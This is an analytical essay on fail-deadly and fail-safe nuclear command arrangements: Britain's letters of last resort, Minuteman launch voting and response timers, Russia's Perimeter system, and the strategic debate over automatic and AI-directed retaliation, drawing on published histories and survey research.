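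One way to share the means is to divide a code among several people. The cryptographers George Blakley and Adi Shamir independently invented such methods in 1979. In a simple version, the code is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Suppose the code is 7 and the line rises by 3 with each step to the right. Three officers each receive one of the line's heights after one, two and three steps, which are 10, 13 and 16.

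If the first and third officers meet, they can see that the line rises by 6 over two steps, or 3 per step. They follow it back one step from 10 and find 7. One officer alone has only a single point, and many lines pass through it. Practical schemes use a form of arithmetic in which a single point gives no clue to the code.

*Nuclear Command and Control* describes how a government could activate a backup system of this kind in a time of tension, so that combinations of office holders or field commanders could arm weapons. Military versions typically require any two people from a larger group. The group must be large enough for two members to survive and be willing to act, and the rules must prevent one person from ending up with two shares when a colleague dies.

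Pre-delegation matters less if the president decides before the attack arrives, because communications would probably still be working. Blair (2014) quotes General Lee Butler, a former commander of US strategic forces, who said that official policy assumed the country could absorb the first wave of an attack. According to Butler, operational planners never accepted this and built a process that pushed the president to launch before the first warhead landed.

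### Letters of last resort

Britain gives its submarine commanders instructions to follow if the government no longer exists. Each new prime minister writes four identical letters, one for each of the country's ballistic missile submarines, and the navy keeps each letter in a safe on board. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, the British government worried that a submarine commander under the US system might be unable to arm the missiles if the president and all legal successors were dead. The officers of a British submarine therefore control safes that hold what is needed to arm its missiles, and if they agree, they can fire without a code from shore.

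The full procedure for opening the letter is secret. According to public accounts, including those of the historian Peter Hennessy, the commander must first establish that Britain has been destroyed and has no functioning government. The checks reportedly include trying to contact naval headquarters and listening for BBC Radio 4. The commander needs several consistent signs, so radio silence alone is not enough. Because a submarine is hard to find, its commander can spend days checking, whereas a missile crew under attack may have only minutes.

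Only the prime minister who writes a letter knows what it orders. The choices usually reported are:

- retaliate;
- do not retaliate;
- use the commander's own judgement;
- join the forces of an ally, such as the United States or Australia, if that is still possible.

The same loss of contact can therefore lead to different outcomes, depending on the letter. A letter that forbids retaliation blocks use after Britain has been destroyed. One that leaves the choice to the commander or sends the submarine to an ally transfers the decision. A letter that orders retaliation comes closest to a fail-deadly design, because the loss of the government puts an existing order into effect. Officers must still judge that the conditions are met, read the letter and agree to fire.

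Because an enemy cannot know which instruction a submarine carries, a prime minister who has privately decided against retaliation can still leave the threat of it in place.

### Minuteman and the unanswered prompt

Some arrangements in the Minuteman III force block use, and others keep a launch possible after the underground crews are dead. Each squadron of 50 missiles has five underground launch control centres, each with a crew of two officers. Every crew is primarily responsible for ten missiles but can command all 50.

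The launch order contains the unlock code that crews use to *enable* the missiles. An Air Force officer in Wiese's *The myth of the big red button* compares this step to cocking a pistol. The two officers in a centre then turn their keys and switches at the same time, which sends a *launch vote*. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* notes that the keys in older centres were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both.

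A launch normally needs votes from two separate crews. This requirement restrains a crew that tries to launch without orders, and another crew can also send a command to stop the launch. But a single crew cannot block a proper order by refusing to vote, since two others can launch the missiles. Wiese adds that several launch centres together can override one that tries to inhibit an authorised launch.

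Voting also lets the squadron keep working after some losses. If each of the five centres had an independent 50 percent chance of surviving an attack, at least two would survive 81 percent of the time. All five would survive only 3 percent of the time, so a rule that needed every crew would nearly always fail. However, the centres face the same attack, so their chances of survival are not independent, and a large strike could destroy all of them.

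As a backup, the Air Force has had airborne crews ready since 1967 to launch the missiles by radio if the underground crews cannot (Kuehn, 2017, *ALCS celebrates 50 years*). The programme is still running, and Air Force Global Strike Command's *Airborne Launch Control System (ALCS) Crew Training and Certification* (2026) set new training rules in August 2026. The airborne crews normally have no access to the armed missiles in peacetime, according to the National Park Service.

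The missiles therefore need a way to switch to airborne control after the underground crews die. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* examines a report in Air Force Magazine that crews must answer a prompt every six hours. If they do not respond within ten minutes, the missiles reportedly start accepting launch commands from an airborne command post.

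This does not launch the missiles, which still need a valid launch code from outside, according to The War Zone. It quotes Robert Hopkins, a retired Air Force pilot, who says that any other control centre can respond to the prompt, that a missed response leads to further inquiries, and that at the time no airborne command post was in the air to answer one. His account differs somewhat from the magazine's, in which ten minutes of silence is enough to change the mode, but in both accounts silence alone does not cause a launch.

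The effect of a missing signal in this system depends on which signal it is.

| What is missing | What happens | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A launch order | The missiles stay in their silos | Blocks use |
| The unlock code | The missiles ignore the crews' launch votes | Blocks use |
| One of five crews | Two other crews can still carry out an order | The system keeps working |
| Every crew's answer to the prompt | The missiles reportedly accept airborne commands | Transfers the means of launch |
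| Both the crews and the airborne post | No one can send a valid command | Blocks use |
| A cancellation of a launch command already sent | The missiles reportedly accept the command after about 30 minutes | Completes a launch |

The response timer is best described as a *transfer* of the means of launch. The airborne crew gains the ability to carry out a launch order but not the president's authority to give one, whereas pre-delegation gives a commander that authority. The timer makes the link between the president and the missiles more fail-operational, but the missiles still do not launch without an order.

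The timer is also fail-deadly under a broad definition, because the loss of the crews enables retaliation by another route, but that definition is too coarse to be useful here. It would cover both a missile that still needs a coded order from an aircraft and a machine that fires when it stops receiving a radio signal. If a broken display made the crews miss the prompt, the machine would start a war, while the Minuteman would start accepting commands over one more radio channel. A wrong Minuteman launch would still require someone to send a false command with valid codes.

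That extra channel carries some risk because it gives an intruder another way to reach the missiles. The risk also depends on who is in the aircraft. If a general on board had pre-delegated authority and the necessary codes, the timer and the pre-delegation together could lead to a launch without contact with the president. A person would still make the decision, but nobody could judge the arrangement's safety from the timer alone.

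The last row of the table comes closer to what "fail-deadly" suggests. According to Blair's 2010 Time article, *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?*, missiles that receive a launch command wait about 30 minutes for crews to cancel it, and accept it if none does. This delay presumably applies when only one crew has voted, because two votes normally start the launch at once. It lets a lone surviving crew carry out a real order, but it also lets an unauthorised command succeed if no other crew can reach the missiles in time. Such a loss of contact is possible. *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) reports that a control centre in Wyoming lost communication with 50 missiles for nearly 45 minutes.

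The missiles' default targets limit the damage from some of these errors. Minuteman missiles normally point at open ocean, so one launched by accident should fall into the sea. Blair warned that this default would not stop a rogue crew or an intruder, who could select a real target with a few keystrokes.

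## Perimeter and the question of automatic launch

Perimeter is a Soviet-built command system, still in Russian service, that can carry a launch order to nuclear missiles after an attack has destroyed the leadership and the ordinary communication lines. Most former insiders, and the one Soviet document that bears directly on whether it launches automatically, point to a system in which people in a bunker make the final decision. Western writers often call it the Dead Hand and describe it as a machine that launches by itself. In both accounts, a loss of communications is not enough to start a launch, because several other conditions must hold at the same time.

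### From peacetime to a launch order

In the second half of the 1960s, a Soviet government commission recommended that the country ride out a nuclear attack and then retaliate. This strategy needed a command system that would still work while warheads were exploding on Soviet territory. Pavel Podvig reconstructs the procedure that followed in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), relying heavily on a 2003 book by Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet missile forces officer who worked on Perimeter. According to Gennady Khromov, whom Podvig interviewed in 2002, the designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

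In its default peacetime state, the equipment physically cannot execute a launch order, even if a crew receives one and wants to obey it. In the American Minuteman force before 1977, by contrast, preventing a launch depended on crews following the rules.

A Russian launch begins when the early-warning system raises an alarm and grades the threat from "a single target" to "a massive launch". The duty officer at the General Staff, the top military headquarters, then sets up a conference call with the political and military leaders. If they agree to act, they send a *preliminary command* from portable terminals, known as "nuclear briefcases". According to Ryabikhin's *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (2019), the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each have a terminal, and permission requires codes from at least two of them.

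The preliminary command connects the channels that a launch order would travel through but does not order a launch, so leaders can send it on weaker evidence than they would want for a launch. The General Staff then waits for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on the country's territory. Even then, the leaders can decline to respond. Khromov told Podvig that they might not have responded to a single missile or even a single explosion, presumably treating it as an accident.

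An attack could kill the leaders while they wait, so the preliminary command also authorises at least one reserve command post to issue the launch order itself. The post must first confirm that nuclear explosions have occurred and that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post are gone. Podvig writes that outsiders do not know how much freedom the post's operators have.

The order then has to reach the silos, but the cables and radio stations that would normally carry it may have been destroyed. Perimeter therefore uses a *command missile*, which carries a radio transmitter in place of a warhead and broadcasts the launch order as it flies over the missile fields. According to RBC's *What Is the "Dead Hand" (Perimeter) System and How Does It Work*, the Soviet government gave the job to the Yuzhnoye design bureau in 1974, partly because it feared that enemy jamming would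 disrupt the normal channels. The missile has a range of about 4,500 km, and its signal goes to individual silos, bypassing every intermediate headquarters. The United States had a similar relay, the Emergency Rocket Communications System.

### The test of 13 November 1984

On that day, US intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles launched about 40 minutes apart, and nothing about them seemed remarkable. Blair later learned from interviews that they belonged to a single exercise, which ran as follows:

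1. The General Staff, working from a simulated war room in Leningrad, sent a "fail deadly" message to a radio station in the Moscow military district.
2. The message contained part of the unlock codes that the General Staff withheld from lower levels. With this part, the station could form a valid launch order without further help.
3. The station sent the order to a communications rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site in southern Russia.
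4. The rocket flew within radio range of SS-18 missiles in Kazakhstan and relayed the order.
5. One SS-18 left its silo and flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

Smith (2009), in *The Dead Hand*, gives the same two launch sites. RBC, citing the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, reports that the command missile took off near Polotsk in Belarus, more than 1,000 km from Kapustin Yar. It places the second missile's launch at Baikonur in Kazakhstan, which is consistent with the other accounts. The sources also differ on when Perimeter entered service. RBC gives January 1985, and Ryabikhin gives 1986, citing the Russian defence ministry's website.

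The test is good evidence that an order relayed by one rocket could launch another missile without its local crew. It does not show who, if anyone, approved the order at the radio station, because a satellite would have recorded the same two launches whether an officer or an automatic circuit had triggered them.

### Who decides in the bunker

Blair wrote in 1993 that a small team would carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest of the system was "totally automated". Electronic devices would detect the explosions and the break in communications, compose the launch order and transmit it to the command missiles. Blair based this account on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and US officials corroborated key details. He did not name his sources, so other researchers cannot check whether those sources had worked on the finished system or on a proposal.

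Yarynich, speaking under his own name, gave a different account. Thompson (2009), who interviewed him for Wired magazine, describes a system that lies dormant until a high official switches it on in a crisis. If it then detects a nuclear explosion and finds the line to the General Staff dead, it transfers launch authority to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, and that person must decide whether to launch. Yarynich himself could not say whether he would have launched.

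The journalist David Hoffman likewise describes three duty officers in a globe-shaped bunker deep underground, who would decide whether to launch the command missiles. In *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, a summary of his book on the period, he traces the project to Soviet leaders' fear that American missiles could kill them within minutes. According to Hoffman, Soviet planners drew up a fully automatic version but then thought it crazy.

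All of these accounts put people in the bunker, but they disagree about whether those people have a choice. Even Blair's version, in which the crew's procedure contains no decision, still needs the crew to carry it out, and they could refuse. Blair seems to have softened his description later, since the writer Ron Rosenbaum quoted him in 2007 as calling the retaliation "semi-automatic".

The best single piece of evidence is a 1985 Soviet document reproduced in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2006). In it, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee department responsible for the military industry, complained that a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system had not received enough attention. Leaders would have activated the system in a crisis and told the adversary. Podvig concludes that the idea lacked support among the leadership and that the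 command system never operated in this mode.

The date strengthens this conclusion. By 1985 the Soviet Union had tested Perimeter's relay and, according to RBC, had put the system on duty. If Perimeter had already been fully automatic, an official in Belyakov's position would probably have known, and would have had little reason to ask for such a system. But the document describes only the situation in 1985. Podvig's "never" also depends on there being no later document that contradicts it, and secrecy could explain why none has appeared, too.

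Testimony from other former officials is less tidy. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, collected interviews with them for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, and the National Security Archive published the study in 2009 under the heading *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. Four men who spoke about the Dead Hand in the early 1990s gave four versions:

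- Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said that a system existed which would launch all missiles automatically once someone had activated it in a crisis.
- Vitaly Katayev, a former Central Committee adviser, said that it was operational by the early 1980s but not completely automatic.
- Andrian Danilevich, a former adviser to the chief of the General Staff, said that the military had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it as too dangerous.
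- Viktor Surikov, of a missile research institute, said that engineers had designed the automatic system but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev had turned it down on Korobushin's advice.

According to Surikov, Korobushin opposed the system that Korobushin himself described as real. One of them may have misremembered, or they may have meant different things by the same name. Podvig uses "Perimeter" only for the communication system with its command missiles, whereas Blair's "doomsday machine" also includes the sensors and the logic that produces the launch order. Under Podvig's definition, someone could truthfully say that Perimeter was in service but the automatic launch system was not.

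On balance, the evidence suggests that a launch required a human decision. Three of the four officials deny that a fully automatic version was in service, and Yarynich and the Belyakov document support them. However, Thompson's article and much of Podvig's reconstruction rely on Yarynich's recollections, so agreement among those three is weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources would be.

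### The system today

General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty. Adevărul's *PERIMETR, „Mâna Moartă” a Rusiei* quotes him in Romanian as saying that Perimeter's missiles can carry an order to launchers when it cannot reach them otherwise. This describes a way of delivering an order that someone has given, which fits Podvig's account.

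In September 2026, the Sunday Times, the Danish outlet Danwatch and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group, published reports on the command post inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. Yesina (2026), in *Russia Has Modernised the Perimeter Nuclear Retaliation System*, summarises the procurement records behind the reports, which list large deliveries of building material to "object 1335" between 2018 and 2024. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, disputes the claim, made by many outlets, that Russia had reactivated the Dead Hand, because Russia had never permanently switched it off. He accepts that the site was significantly upgraded but sees no sign in the evidence that the principles of command have changed.

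One claim from the same weeks does point to a change. According to Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*, one of Perimeter's developers says that modernisation has made it possible to skip the final human decision once the system is active in the relevant mode. Khodorkovsky is an exiled opponent of the Russian government, and he is relaying the claim second-hand. A developer would be well placed to know what the equipment can do, though, and because the claim is about capability, it could be true even if no Russian leader has ever approved that mode. Construction records and a timeline of the bunker cannot confirm the claim or rule it out.

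Ryabikhin mentions unconfirmed information that Perimeter's central component runs on artificial intelligence software. He gives no source and writes in the same passage that the system's characteristics and capabilities are unknown. The claim is too weak to support any conclusion about machine learning in Perimeter.

Since 2020, Russia's stated doctrine has explicitly included the option of launch-on-warning. Podvig thinks the statement may be meant to add to an attacker's uncertainty, and that the basic procedure has probably stayed the same.

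### The launch condition, one input at a time

The conditions for a launch by the reserve command post form a logical AND, which is true only if every part of it is true:

**launch = P and E and (not C) and H**

P is true if the post has received the preliminary command, E if the sensors report nuclear explosions, C if the post still has contact with the leadership or with the General Staff's central command post, and H if the people on duty decide to launch. In the fully automatic mode that Belyakov wanted, H would drop out of the formula.

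This simplifies Podvig's and Yarynich's descriptions, and the real circuits are secret, but it is enough to show what happens when each signal is missing.

| Input | Launch requires | A missing signal reads as | Effect of the missing signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, preliminary command | Command received | No command | Blocks launch |
| E, explosion sensors | Explosions reported | No explosion, if the sensors need power to report one | Blocks launch |
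| C, contact | No contact | No contact | Satisfies a launch condition |
| H, crew decision | Crew acts | No action | Blocks launch |

Perimeter is fail-deadly because its launch condition requires the absence of contact. Contact is the only input whose loss counts in favour of launch. If a power failure silenced every device at once, the post would lose contact but would also receive no explosion report, so the launch condition would stay false.

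Until the leaders send the preliminary command, Perimeter stays in its blocking state, and its equipment cannot transmit or execute a launch order. This protects against sensor faults in peacetime, but it also means that Perimeter would not retaliate if a surprise attack killed the leaders before they could reach their terminals. For Perimeter to work, the leaders need a few minutes of warning to send the command, unless they have already sent it during a crisis.

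A preliminary command that the leaders send by mistake, after a false alarm for example, does not by itself cause a launch, because three other barriers remain. The danger grows the longer the system stays active. Barrett, in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, points out that if Russia left it on in calm periods, there would be some risk of a mistaken launch even without a crisis. Once contact is lost, the leaders may also have no way to cancel the command. Public accounts do not explain how the post would handle this.

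If the explosion sensors stick off, E stays false even if a real attack destroys Moscow. The post then blocks a retaliation that the leaders authorised in advance, which is close to a failed launch. If the sensors stick on, E is always true, and a loss of contact would be enough to bring the decision to the crew.

Barrett lists several kinds of sensor, for light, radioactivity, seismic shock and air pressure. The rule that combines their readings determines whether the system is more likely to report a false explosion or miss a real one. Suppose there are four sensors, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of reporting an explosion that did not happen and a 1 percent chance of missing a real one. If all four must agree, the system gives a false report once in 100 million cases but misses a real explosion about 4 percent of the time. If one is enough, it gives a false report in about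 4 percent of cases and misses a real explosion once in 100 million. The designers could thus push the same hardware toward a wrong launch or a failed one by changing this rule, and outsiders do not know which rule they chose.

Some false reports would come from sensors that were working correctly. In October 1990, an asteroid exploded above the central Pacific with a force of more than one kiloton. US satellites registered it as a possible nuclear event, and the Defense Department took several months to establish the cause. Barrett reports that about eight asteroids a year explode worldwide with at least that force. If the explosions are spread evenly over the Earth, one should occur within 100 km of Moscow about every 2,000 years, and many of those would be too high in the atmosphere to register as a nuclear blast on the ground. The risk from asteroids alone is therefore small, particularly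 if the system is active only in crises.

The link detector could wrongly report that the General Staff has gone silent when it is still functioning. If the sensors have not reported an explosion, nothing happens. If they have, the crew receives authority to launch while the leaders still believe that the decision is theirs.

Thompson's version has a further safeguard. The system shuts down if the post still has contact with the General Staff and between 15 minutes and an hour pass without more signs of attack, on the assumption that living officials can give any necessary order. A detector that wrongly reports silence from the General Staff would disable this safeguard.

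The opposite fault is a detector that reports contact when the General Staff no longer exists. The launch condition then stays false, and in Thompson's version the system switches itself off during a real war. An enemy could try to cause this on purpose, but it would have to keep the line active with convincing false traffic, which is considerably harder than cutting it. By contrast, an attacker facing bombers that turn back without a go-order benefits from jamming their radios.

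The crew blocks the launch if it dies, hesitates or refuses. But if it treats its checklist as binding, H (the crew's input) is true whenever the other conditions are, so the formula gives the same result as it would without H. Blair's and Yarynich's accounts disagree about this input. The disagreement matters in practice only when the instruments are wrong, because only then might a person stop a launch that the circuits would allow.

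Even after the crew decides to launch the command missiles, a fault can prevent the nuclear weapons from being used. If the command missiles fail to take off, or if the silos do not receive their signal, the launch order is not delivered.

No single fault completes the condition, and two independent faults would rarely coincide. If, during a crisis, the sensors had a 1-in-1,000 chance of falsely reporting an attack and the link detector had a 1-in-100 chance of falsely reporting silence, the crew would face both errors once in 100,000 crises. But a real explosion near Moscow that was not an American attack could trigger the sensors and cut the cables in the same second. The link detector would then almost always report silence when the sensors falsely reported an attack, and the chance of both errors would rise toward 1 in 1,000. This would be a common-cause failure, and Perimeter has no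 equivalent of a warhead's weak link.

Barrett's fault tree for a mistaken launch includes a case where terrorists set off one nuclear weapon near Washington and another near Moscow two minutes later, during a crisis in which Russia has activated the system. The official in the bunker feels the blast, sees that the sensors have registered a nuclear explosion, and finds that the lines to headquarters are dead and ordinary radio and television are off the air. These indications are all accurate, and together they satisfy the conditions for a launch, even though the target country did not attack. The official has about an hour to decide and does not know that Washington was also hit, the fact most likely to raise doubts about who was responsible.

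## The argument for automatic retaliation

The officers in Perimeter's bunker could decide not to launch, and in 1985 Oleg Belyakov wanted more attention for a design that would have left them out. The case for such a design has four premises:

1. An attacker may hope to kill a country's leaders, or cut them off from their forces, before they can respond.
2. A threat of retaliation deters only if the attacker believes it.
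3. Retaliation cannot save a country after an attack has destroyed it, so the survivors might decide against it, and the attacker knows this.
4. A device that launches without a human decision removes that doubt, because nobody can have a change of heart.

The first and third premises give an attacker two reasons to expect no reply. Suppose the attacker sees a 50 percent chance that someone with authority and working communications survives, and a 60 percent chance that this person then orders retaliation. The attacker would then see a 30 percent chance of retaliation. Pre-delegation and better communications can raise the first probability but do little to raise the second. With an automatic device, the chance of retaliation would depend only on the device's reliability.

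Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, set out the case for purely automatic retaliation in his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, though he did so in order to reject it. *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*, an excerpt published by Air Force Magazine in 2014, describes a hypothetical $10 billion device, buried thousands of feet underground, that could destroy all human life. Hundreds of sensors across the United States feed a computer, which sets the device off if, say, five nuclear bombs explode over the country. Kahn wrote that, apart from the risk of coding errors, this would seem to be the ideal deterrent against a direct attack, because a Soviet leader who ordered one would also be killing the Soviet population.

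An argument for automatic retaliation is not always an argument for fail-deadly retaliation, or vice versa. Kahn's machine is automatic, but it is not fail-deadly in the strict sense because it reacts to explosions, whether or not the leaders are still in contact. Most of Perimeter's former insiders describe it as fail-deadly but not automatic.

### Killing the leadership first

*America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019), the most prominent recent proposal for an American system, starts from the first premise. It argues that new weapons are taking away the time a president needs to respond. Soviet bombers would have needed hours to reach the United States, while a land-based missile takes about 30 minutes and a submarine-launched one about 15. A RAND engineer quoted in the paper says a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might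 take six minutes. Hard-to-detect cruise missiles could also fly low and by indirect routes to destroy parts of the command system before the main attack.

Under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. An artificial intelligence system would detect an attack, select the matching response from the approved options and direct it. They point out that this would go well beyond a dead man's switch, since the system would choose the response based on its own assessment of the incoming threat.

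The American system would also act on less evidence than Perimeter, which waits for nuclear explosions and a loss of contact. It would need only a report of incoming weapons, which makes it an automated form of launch-on-warning. The faulty chip of June 1980 produced such a report.

Lowther and McGiffin present the system as one of four options. The others are a retaliatory force that could survive a surprise attack, a policy of striking first when intelligence shows an attack is imminent, and new American weapons that would leave adversaries equally short of time, in the hope of pushing them toward arms control. They say choosing among these is not their main concern. They also concede that artificial intelligence has failed in many ways, and that a learning system could not practise on nuclear wars as AlphaGo Zero practised on games of Go. O'Brien (2019) replied within a month, in *Whither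 Skynet?*, that an American dead hand should remain a "dead issue".

Submarines are the main alternative to automatic retaliation. A missile that arrives in six minutes might kill a president, but it cannot destroy submarines at sea if the attacker doesn't know where they are. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), the political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz call stronger retaliatory forces the surest protection for a nuclear-armed state that faces automated threats. They add that such forces would give states less reason to automate their own defences.

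Lowther and McGiffin object that a country relying on such forces must accept the deaths of many citizens in the first strike, the possible loss of its leaders, and damage to its arsenal and communications. They would also want missiles that move by road and rail, which would radically change modernisation plans that already cost $494 billion over a decade. An automatic system would save those citizens only if it deterred the attack, because a launch order does not stop warheads already on their way. Automation has a clearer advantage in protecting missiles in silos, because it could launch them before they are hit.

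A submarine that survives an attack still needs orders. Britain's letters of last resort provide them in advance, so a state can prepare for the loss of its leaders without having a machine decide. The first premise is strongest for a state with few weapons that could survive an attack and a single leader who keeps all launch authority.

North Korea fits that description. In September 2022, its Supreme People's Assembly passed a law that gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the country's nuclear forces. The law also requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", following a plan decided in advance, if a hostile attack endangers the command and control system. A year later, the assembly added the policy of building up nuclear forces to the constitution. South Korea has openly planned to strike the North's leaders in response to a nuclear attack, which gives Kim a reason to make clear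 that killing him would not prevent retaliation.

The law leaves open whether "automatically" refers to a machine or to officers carrying out a standing order, which would be a form of pre-delegation. Its trigger is also looser than Perimeter's, because an attack only has to endanger the command system and need not be nuclear. A conventional strike on a headquarters, or a cyberattack that North Korean officers mistook for the start of such a strike, could arguably meet the condition.

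### How certain retaliation has to be

The economist Thomas Schelling illustrated the second premise with a character from a Joseph Conrad novel. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, he describes a chemist who supplies anarchists with explosives and walks past the London police unharmed. The chemist carries a flask of nitroglycerin in his jacket and keeps his hand on the trigger. He explains that the explosive protects him only because the police believe he would use it.

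An attacker can be deterred without being certain of retaliation. If it counts the loss from retaliation as ten times the gain from a successful attack, attacking makes sense only when the chance of retaliation is below about 10 percent. The 30 percent chance in the earlier example would already deter such an attacker. An automatic device would matter only against an attacker that counts the loss as no more than about three times the gain, perhaps because its leaders expect to lose everything anyway.

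Responsible human leaders find it hard to appear irrational when that would be useful, but they also cannot credibly promise restraint. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, President Kennedy announced that the United States would treat any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against the Western hemisphere as a Soviet attack requiring "a full retaliatory response". Schelling thought this threat was inconsistent with Kennedy's policy of proportionate responses but still believable, because a single nuclear explosion in North America could have set off an all-out war even if Kennedy had promised to respond in proportion.

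A defender of automation can reply that leaders in a crisis may not weigh gains and losses so calmly, and that some will persuade themselves that a 30 percent risk is only 5 percent. A publicly known machine leaves less room for wishful thinking. This is a fair point, but it assumes that an attacker who underestimates the risk of human retaliation would judge the risk of automatic retaliation accurately.

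### Retaliation that serves no purpose

The third premise, that people might not retaliate, is plausible because someone who survives the destruction of their country gains nothing by killing tens of millions of people in another. Yarynich, who worked on Perimeter, could not say whether he would have launched, and a British prime minister can forbid retaliation in a secret letter.

People do many things in war that bring them no benefit. Schelling used the national border as a rough line between threats that others believe without being told and threats that a government has to make believable. Nobody doubted that American troops would defend California, but he had heard French people doubt that those troops would defend France. He noted that countries expect their soldiers to defend the homeland even when the effort is futile. Anger, duty or training could lead officers to retaliate after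 their country was destroyed, and an attacker could not rule this out.

The doubt is greater when a leader threatens nuclear war over something less than national survival, because that leader still has cities to lose. Automation would add most to such threats. In a 1959 conversation about Berlin, the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev warned the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the Americans sent in tanks, "our rockets will fly automatically". Khrushchev's colleagues repeated "automatically" in chorus.

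Kahn took the idea to its limit with a second imaginary device, the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine. Its computer receives information about world affairs as well as explosions. The United States publishes a list of everything the Soviet Union must not do, and the machine blows up the world if the computer detects a violation. Kahn expected the Soviets to rush to build their own machine and publish their own list. The two lists would almost certainly conflict, since the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side from building a Doomsday Machine.

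### A device that cannot choose

The fourth premise comes from the theory of commitment, in which a person gains bargaining power by giving up options. In Schelling's example, an army has a bridge behind it, and the enemy expects it to retreat if they keep advancing. If the army burns the bridge, it has to fight even if it would rather retreat, and the enemy must take that into account when deciding whether to attack.

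Schelling applied the same reasoning to nuclear threats. He argued that a government could rationally bind itself to carry out a terrible threat, because doing so would deter the adversary and the threat would never have to be carried out. He said this would work only if the adversary believed the government was bound, understood exactly what would trigger the threat, and had control over its own actions.

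He doubted that the United States could meet the first of these, because the Soviets would expect the Americans to think again and find a way to offer what his children called "one more chance". He looked instead for situations in which a government could not help reacting, or would pay an overwhelming cost if it did not. For example, Chiang Kai-shek, the leader of Taiwan, moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, an island just off the Chinese mainland. Evacuating them under fire would have been so difficult that they would have had to fight, and the United States would probably have had to help them.

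A launch computer is less like a burned bridge than supporters of automatic retaliation assume. An enemy can see that a bridge is gone, and an army cannot rebuild it during a battle, but the owners of a launch system may be able to switch it off. If they can, an enemy has reason to expect that they will, and so to doubt that the system will retaliate. But without a way to switch it off, nobody can stop the system after a false alarm.

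According to a Hudson Institute summary of Kahn's book, he wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. A Doomsday Machine does well on the first three and arguably on the fourth, since its $10 billion cost was a fifth of Schelling's $50 billion figure for annual US defence spending. But the machine is inexorable only because no one can control it, so it cannot meet both of those criteria.

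A fail-deadly trigger partly solves this problem. Its owners can cancel retaliation as long as they are alive and in contact, so an attacker who kills them also removes the only people who could stop it. This suits a defence against a surprise attack on the leadership, but it shifts the danger of a mistake to the equipment that reports whether the leaders are still there. It also doesn't help a government win a dispute while its leaders are alive, because they could still back down.

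### Testing an automated threat on British voters and legislators

In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more effective. Cambridge University Press published the study online in January 2026 as *Delegating Destruction*. Their scenario resembles a small version of the Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine, with two forbidden acts and at least one nuclear weapon as the punishment.

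In the scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. All participants first read a version in which President Putin warns NATO not to fire missiles at Russian forces in Estonia or send strike aircraft against them, without mentioning nuclear weapons. They then read a version with an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon against Britain and other European countries at the first sign of either action. In the human-controlled form, Putin would make the final decision. In the automated form, Russia's artificial intelligence systems would launch the weapon if its early-warning systems detected the missiles or aircraft. In both forms, participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and in the automated form they also read that the system was switched on.

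The participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. They also rated how strongly they would support Britain crossing it.

| Sample | Threats each person read | Belief that Russia would launch | Willingness to back down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 UK citizens, September 2023 | One, chosen at random | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation |
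| About 1,060 UK citizens, February 2024 | One, chosen at random, with milder wording | Higher with automation | No significant difference |
| 117 members of parliament, October 2024 | Both, in random order | No significant difference | About 9 points higher with automation |

Schwartz and Horowitz's War on the Rocks article of August 2026 gives slightly different figures. They write that they surveyed over 1,000 citizens and that automation raised the public's belief in a Russian launch by over 13 percentage points. The sample size matches their second public survey, so the 13 points probably come from that survey too. The main text of the preprint gives an exact figure for this question only in the first survey, where the difference was 12.3 points. It also reports a rise of over 13 points in the first survey, but that was for a separate question about whether Russia would use a nuclear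 weapon by mistake.

The 9 points refer to the legislators' willingness to back down, which is a separate result from the 13. In a sample of 117, a 9-point difference is about ten or eleven people. On average, the legislators found the threat about as believable with automation as without it, putting the chance of a Russian launch at 39.1 percent and 38.5 percent respectively.

This combination fits poorly with the fourth premise, that automation works by making the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two other explanations. The legislators may have been less sure of their estimate when nobody could bargain with the machine, so they chose the course that avoided the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters when the threat was unprecedented. If the first explanation is right, automation influenced the legislators by making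 them less certain what would happen.

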